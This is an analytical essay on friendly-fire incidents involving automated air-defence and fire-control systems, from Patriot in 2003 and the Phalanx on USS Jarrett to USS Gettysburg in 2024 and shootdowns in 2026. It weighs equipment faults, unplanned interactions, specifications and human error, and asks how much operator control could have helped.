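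### What the Defense Science Board found

The Board examined all three incidents and found three general weaknesses. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, air-defence systems did not share and match their data as well as people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot ran largely automatically, and operators were trained to trust its software.

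The Board thought this way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but not the war of 2003. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, so the same automation also protected troops well.

The evidence for the general weaknesses is strong, but it is weaker for individual causes. The Board said there was often too little data to determine exactly what had failed, and its full report is classified.

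### Why a tiny error rate was not enough

With 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot units, the Board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. Suppose there were 2 million, and that one in a million led to a mistaken launch that destroyed the aircraft:

2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2 expected shootdowns

At that rate, the chance of finishing the war without a shootdown would be about 14%. Because real missiles were so rare, friendly aircraft would also make up a large share of the system's targets. If it engaged all 9 missiles and 2 friendly aircraft, 18% of its targets would be friendly, the same share as for US Patriot units in 2003, even though it handled 99.9999% of friendly encounters correctly.

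The error rate is an assumption chosen for the example, and the agreement does not confirm it. Two events in 2 million encounters are consistent with any rate from about 0.1 to 3.6 errors per million. The encounters are also not independent, because an aircraft with a broken IFF is at higher risk from every battery it passes.

If an independent second check stopped 95% of mistaken launches but also 5% of justified ones, expected mistaken shootdowns would fall from 2 to 0.1, and an average of 0.45 of the 9 missiles would get through because of the check. That may be a good trade, but in an attack with 200 missiles, the same check would let through an average of 10.

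### How much people could have done

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. The main objection is that a heavy attack leaves little time for it. If 20 missiles arrive together and a crew has one minute to review them at 10 seconds each, it can review six, and 14 will get no review. Hawley, who is otherwise critical of the automatic mode, accepts that such an attack requires a high level of automation.

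Tight restrictions can weaken a defence even in a lighter attack. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission for every launch, including in self-defence. Hawley says that getting permission often takes too long against ballistic missiles, and that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

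There is also little reason to expect a person at the console to catch most errors. Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then intervening within seconds. According to *Machine Failing*, more experienced crews would probably not have greatly reduced the risk, because they would still have had very little time and information. People also mistake friendly forces for threats without automation. CNA describes American pilots near Basra who saw the orange panels that marked British vehicles as friendly, took them for rockets and attacked, killing a soldier.

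CNA proposes using human judgement earlier, when there is time to think. In the Patriot cases, planners could have narrowed the missile criteria to Iraq's known weapons and routed returning aircraft away from the batteries. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors. These measures take no time during an attack, so the objection about heavy attacks hardly applies to them. But they depend on good predictions, since narrow criteria could miss a missile that nobody knew the enemy had.

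The standby arrangement for the final decision was sensible but needed a better design. The computer could handle the details of an engagement while a person decided whether to release the launchers, using a display that also showed nearby friendly aircraft. In a mass attack, the commander could release all the launchers at once. The Army would have to test such a design with realistic crews. Hawley reports that in a 2006 trial of revised Patriot software and a new command centre, crews were still poorly trained and mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too common.

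## Other fire-control failures, 1991 to 2026

Like Patriot, an automatic gun on the American frigate USS Jarrett fired on its own side. On 25 February 1991, the day a Scud killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, the gun shot at a cloud of decoys off Kuwait and hit the battleship USS Missouri.

### The gun on USS Jarrett

Missouri was shelling the coast to make Iraq expect a landing from the sea, and several smaller ships were protecting the battleship. Shortly before 5 a.m., Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles. One soon fell into the sea, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the other. Jarrett had a Phalanx, a rapid-firing 20 mm gun with its own radar that destroys missiles at close range, but the Silkworm never came close enough for the gun to fire.

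According to TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the accident happened that afternoon, during a false alarm. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well. The crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned the other ships that a missile was probably on its way. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship, and the chaff came down between Missouri and Jarrett. Jarrett's Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of the rounds hit Missouri. The Navy later described the damage as superficial.

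Accounts differ on the time and circumstances, and some place the shots during the real missile attack that morning. The interaction was the same in either version. Three rules were involved in the afternoon one:

- Exeter's crew: warn the other ships of a likely missile launch.
- Missouri's crew: launch chaff when a missile may be coming.
- Jarrett's Phalanx in automatic mode: fire at whatever the radar classifies as an incoming missile.

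Each rule makes sense alone, but chaff works by looking like a target on radar, and the Phalanx uses radar to find its targets. As with the fire and leak controllers in the house, one device set off the other through the physical world, without the two exchanging any messages.

The main safeguard was the gun's standby mode, in which it could not fire by itself. A missile alarm gives a crew reason to launch chaff and to take the gun off standby, so this safeguard was likely to be off whenever chaff was in the air. A block on firing in Missouri's direction would have prevented the hits but would also have weakened Jarrett's defence against a real missile from that side.

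### The Lohatlha accident and the software that was not to blame

In October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and wounded 15 during an exercise at the South African Army's Lohatlha training centre. Technicians had just repaired the gun. When it next fired, it swung 90 degrees to the left and shot eight shells in two seconds. People often cite the accident as a case of runaway software, and an early story on the South African news site ITWeb was headlined "Did software kill soldiers?"

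Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted*, on the same site, that a military board of inquiry and the police both found a mechanical failure. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Army Technology, a trade publication, reports that inspectors found broken spring pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type.

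The inquiry also ruled out negligence. Richard Young, who runs a defence technology company, disputed that finding, saying the available information suggested that the gun's end-stops were missing. These would have kept the gun from turning outside a set arc and disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems.

A gun with a broken gearbox connection and a gun with faulty software could look the same to a witness, because both might turn and fire without an order. Only an examination of the gun can show which fault it had. The army was investigating its own accident, so its finding deserves some caution, but the police agreed with it, and ten guns with broken pins are good physical evidence. Lohatlha therefore does not belong in a count of accidents caused by weapon software. The case is also a reason to distrust explanations of other accidents given before anyone has examined the equipment.

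End-stops would probably have helped whichever explanation was right, because they limit where a gun can point regardless of why it is turning.

### USS Gettysburg's two launches

Early on 22 December 2024 (just before midnight on 21 December GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier to land. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected in time. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet and fell into the sea.

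The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) briefly summarizes the investigation.

The carrier's strike group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier. On the evening of the incident, it carried out its first strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, who responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, so the crew had good reason to think more missiles might come.

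Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, explains how the group divided the work. Gettysburg directed air and missile defence for all the ships, while an officer on Truman controlled the fighters. The group used "command by negation", which means that subordinates may act on their commander's general intentions unless a superior stops them. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructs the last minutes from the investigation:

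1. At 11:23 p.m. Greenwich time, Gettysburg detected two objects approaching.
2. At 11:24, the ship announced by radio that it was engaging the first one, and fired in self-defence. The target was a jet at 2,000 feet that had already checked in with the carrier for landing.
3. About 40 seconds later, the ship fired at the second jet, which was 5 nautical miles behind the first and at 5,000 feet.

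Air Force Times puts the launches about a minute later. It also reports that at 11:25 a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", and that a member of the strike group's staff saw friendly markings appear on what the group had labelled a missile. The officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

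The first jet's crew watched the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone. They realised they were the target only when the missile changed course towards them.

### Why the safeguards did not help

Gettysburg's crew had several ways to find out that the jets were friendly, and the strike group's commanders could have stopped the ship from firing. The table draws on Shukla, Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

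| Safeguard | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| IFF | The ship's equipment failed often, and its data did not correlate with the shared track network |
| Link 16, a data link on which aircraft report their own positions | The ship lost the link repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening |
| The ship's main radar | A helicopter was landing on the ship, which required reduced radar coverage until shortly before the launches |
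| An early-warning aircraft overhead | Its radar had problems |
| The plan for the night's flights | Gettysburg's crew had only a few printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters |
| A superior's power to stop the launch | Nobody used it |

The shared track network is the Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from ships and aircraft into one picture. A jet can reply correctly to an IFF query and still appear as "unknown" if the ship's system does not attach the reply to the right track in that picture.

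The crew had plenty of evidence that IFF was unreliable. According to Shukla, the ship's log recorded an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the week before the shootdown, when there should have been none. In the last five hours the equipment failed and needed resetting five times. Standing orders required every ship to have fully working IFF, but the crew did not report the failures to the strike group. The watch changed while the jets were returning, and the Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the fault.

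That ignorance matters because operators may treat a missing IFF reply as evidence of a threat. In an invented example, 1,000 objects approach, of which 100 are missiles, which never reply, and 900 are friendly aircraft. If 98% of the aircraft reply, 18 stay silent, so a silent object has an 85% chance of being a missile. If a fault cuts the reply rate to 50%, 450 aircraft stay silent and the chance falls to 18%. An operator who doesn't know about the fault would still put it at 85%.

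The assumption that IFF was working was therefore worth monitoring, and the ship was already recording the necessary data. A warning next to each unknown object, such as "five IFF failures since 6 p.m.", would have alerted the new operators to the problem even if nobody on the previous watch mentioned it.

The ship's ordinary procedures also interfered with each other. The helicopter landing reduced radar coverage just as the jets came in. The jets had turned off their electronic-warfare equipment to land, as usual, and were descending towards the ships, where a missile would also have been heading. As with the Tornado in 2003, a normal return to base looked like an attack to a crew that could not identify the aircraft.

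The helicopter was also in danger. Nobody told its crew about the launches. The first missile's glare flooded their night-vision goggles as they approached the deck, and Gettysburg fired the second while they were still nearby.

### A cruiser that had rarely worked with its group

Gettysburg had been with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the incident. Its crew took no part in planning that night's strikes. One strike group official told investigators that the two-day joint exercise before the deployment should have been longer, because it left no time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

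During the night, the Houthi response led commanders to reassign some strike aircraft to defence. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called the chain of command to object. By the time the last jets approached, some people on watch believed every friendly aircraft had already landed, but several were still in the air, including tankers and defending fighters.

A crew that had worked with the carrier for longer might have noticed the mistake, since returning jets follow a pattern. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the cruiser's air defences had received major upgrades as part of a deep modernisation, which Gettysburg was the first of its class to complete.

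### How much blame belongs to the captain

Investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available to the captain. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their verdict that it was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second launch.

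Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* also reports criticism that crew members at several levels relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

The Navy's official summary lists three contributing factors: too little joint training, too little cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up when a colleague or superior seems to be wrong. The summary does not mention the equipment, but a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg and many other American warships use. Another officer said that the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers. Some of the repairs were still under way in December 2025, and the Navy had also started 15 training initiatives.

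The summary therefore attributes too much of the shootdown to the people involved. A better crew might have avoided it that night, but other ships would still have had the IFF fault. The captain's decision is still hard to defend, because other data showed that the jets were friendly. The investigation is the best available evidence on both points, but the redactions make it impossible to tell exactly what appeared on each operator's screen.

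Shukla's broader lesson is that command by negation suits a force whose identification systems and data links all work. If a superior's veto is late or lost, the launch goes ahead. As with the painkiller pump, requiring approval is safer when a message fails to arrive, but a ship waiting for approval could lose its only chance to stop a real missile.

Shukla proposes putting airspace control and air defence under one authority and tightening the rules for firing when equipment is failing. The second proposal is stronger because a ship can apply a stricter rule by itself, while a central commander would depend on the same data links that kept failing on Gettysburg. For example, the captain might keep the freedom to fire while IFF is working, but need a second source of identification once the log shows repeated faults. The stricter rule would still delay the response to a real missile, so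 the Navy would have to test how often that delay would be fatal.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, according to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely, and the command said it was investigating the cause.

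Public accounts disagree on what kind of weapon was involved. Sources who had seen an initial report told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) calls this claim uncorroborated. It also describes a June interview on Iranian state television in which pilots said they had bombed a US base in Kuwait from very low altitude and confused the Kuwaiti defenders. The pilots had an obvious interest in taking credit, but their story is consistent with the American statement that Iranian aircraft were attacking.

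New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) says the general view was that a Patriot missile was responsible, and links the shootdown to concerns about automated weapons. It offers no evidence that automation contributed, and acknowledges that the public may never learn whether software or people were at fault. If the Journal's sources are right, a fighter pilot fired the missiles, not an automatic ground battery.

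Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, blames the lack of a shared air picture. In this account, Kuwaiti radar operators followed their procedures, but the procedures assumed that all allied forces could see the same tracks. This is plausible, and it would be an assumption failure like those in earlier cases. But Laird cites no investigation, and the account would need considerable revision if the shooter was a fighter.

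To assign a cause, investigators would need to establish what fired, whether the F-15s replied to IFF, what the shooter's display showed, and who or what authorised each launch. The last is especially important because three F-15s were lost, and one person or program repeating a misidentification would need a different remedy from several defenders making separate mistakes.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

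On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman. Two days later, in its first public explanation, the American command said the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, after Iran's Revolutionary Guard had launched drones and missiles at ships and US forces in the area. Pitas and Lang (2026) describe this explanation as a preliminary assessment in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The pilot was in good condition.

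An unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the F-16 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). It was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

The Pentagon now calls friendly fire "incorrect targeting". The term describes the result, which could come from a faulty IFF unit, a bad track from another aircraft, loose rules of engagement or a pilot's misjudgement. The investigation was still open, and neither the term nor the preliminary assessment is evidence that an automated system chose the target.

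### Comparing the causes

The table separates four kinds of cause. For Jarrett it follows the version in which the accident happened in the afternoon.

| Case | Equipment fault | Unplanned interaction | Weak specification | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | None reported | Missouri's chaff set off Jarrett's gun | The gun's definition of a missile also fitted chaff | Exeter's crew took smoke for a likely launch |
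| Lohatlha, 2007 | A broken connection in the turning mechanism | None reported | None reported | Disputed: the inquiry found no negligence, but Young alleged missing end-stops |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and data-link failures | A helicopter landing reduced radar coverage as the jets returned | No stricter firing rules while IFF was failing | Unreported faults, a wrong decision to fire and no order to stop |
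| Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The column totals can't reliably show the main cause of fire-control failures, because there are only a few cases, the inquiries differed greatly in depth, and no one writes long reports on aircraft that ships identified correctly. A single accident can also have several necessary causes. On Gettysburg, working IFF would probably have prevented the first launch, and so might a proper handover between watches or a stricter rule for firing. Dividing the blame into percentages that add up to 100 would therefore be misleading.

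"Human error" is the least useful of the four labels for choosing a remedy. A weak specification is also a human error, made earlier and with more time to think. The operators who took over on Gettysburg misread the jets partly because nobody had told them about the IFF fault, and more careful operators would still have lacked that information. An inquiry into whether a captain acted reasonably will tend to find errors by the captain, even when changing the equipment would protect more ships.

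Jarrett is the clearest example of an unplanned interaction, because the gun and the chaff both worked as designed. It is also the only case in the table where the evidence shows a weapon choosing its target automatically. People on Gettysburg chose to fire, and a part broke at Lohatlha. The evidence for blaming automation across all these cases is therefore weak, though automated systems supplied much of the misleading information that Gettysburg's crew acted on.

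The better-documented losses of friendly aircraft are the Tornado and Navy F/A-18 shootdowns of 2003 and the Gettysburg shootdown of 2024. In each case, information that could have identified the aircraft either did not reach the people firing or reached them but they did not use it. The crews expected missiles and fired before anyone had resolved the missing or conflicting identification.
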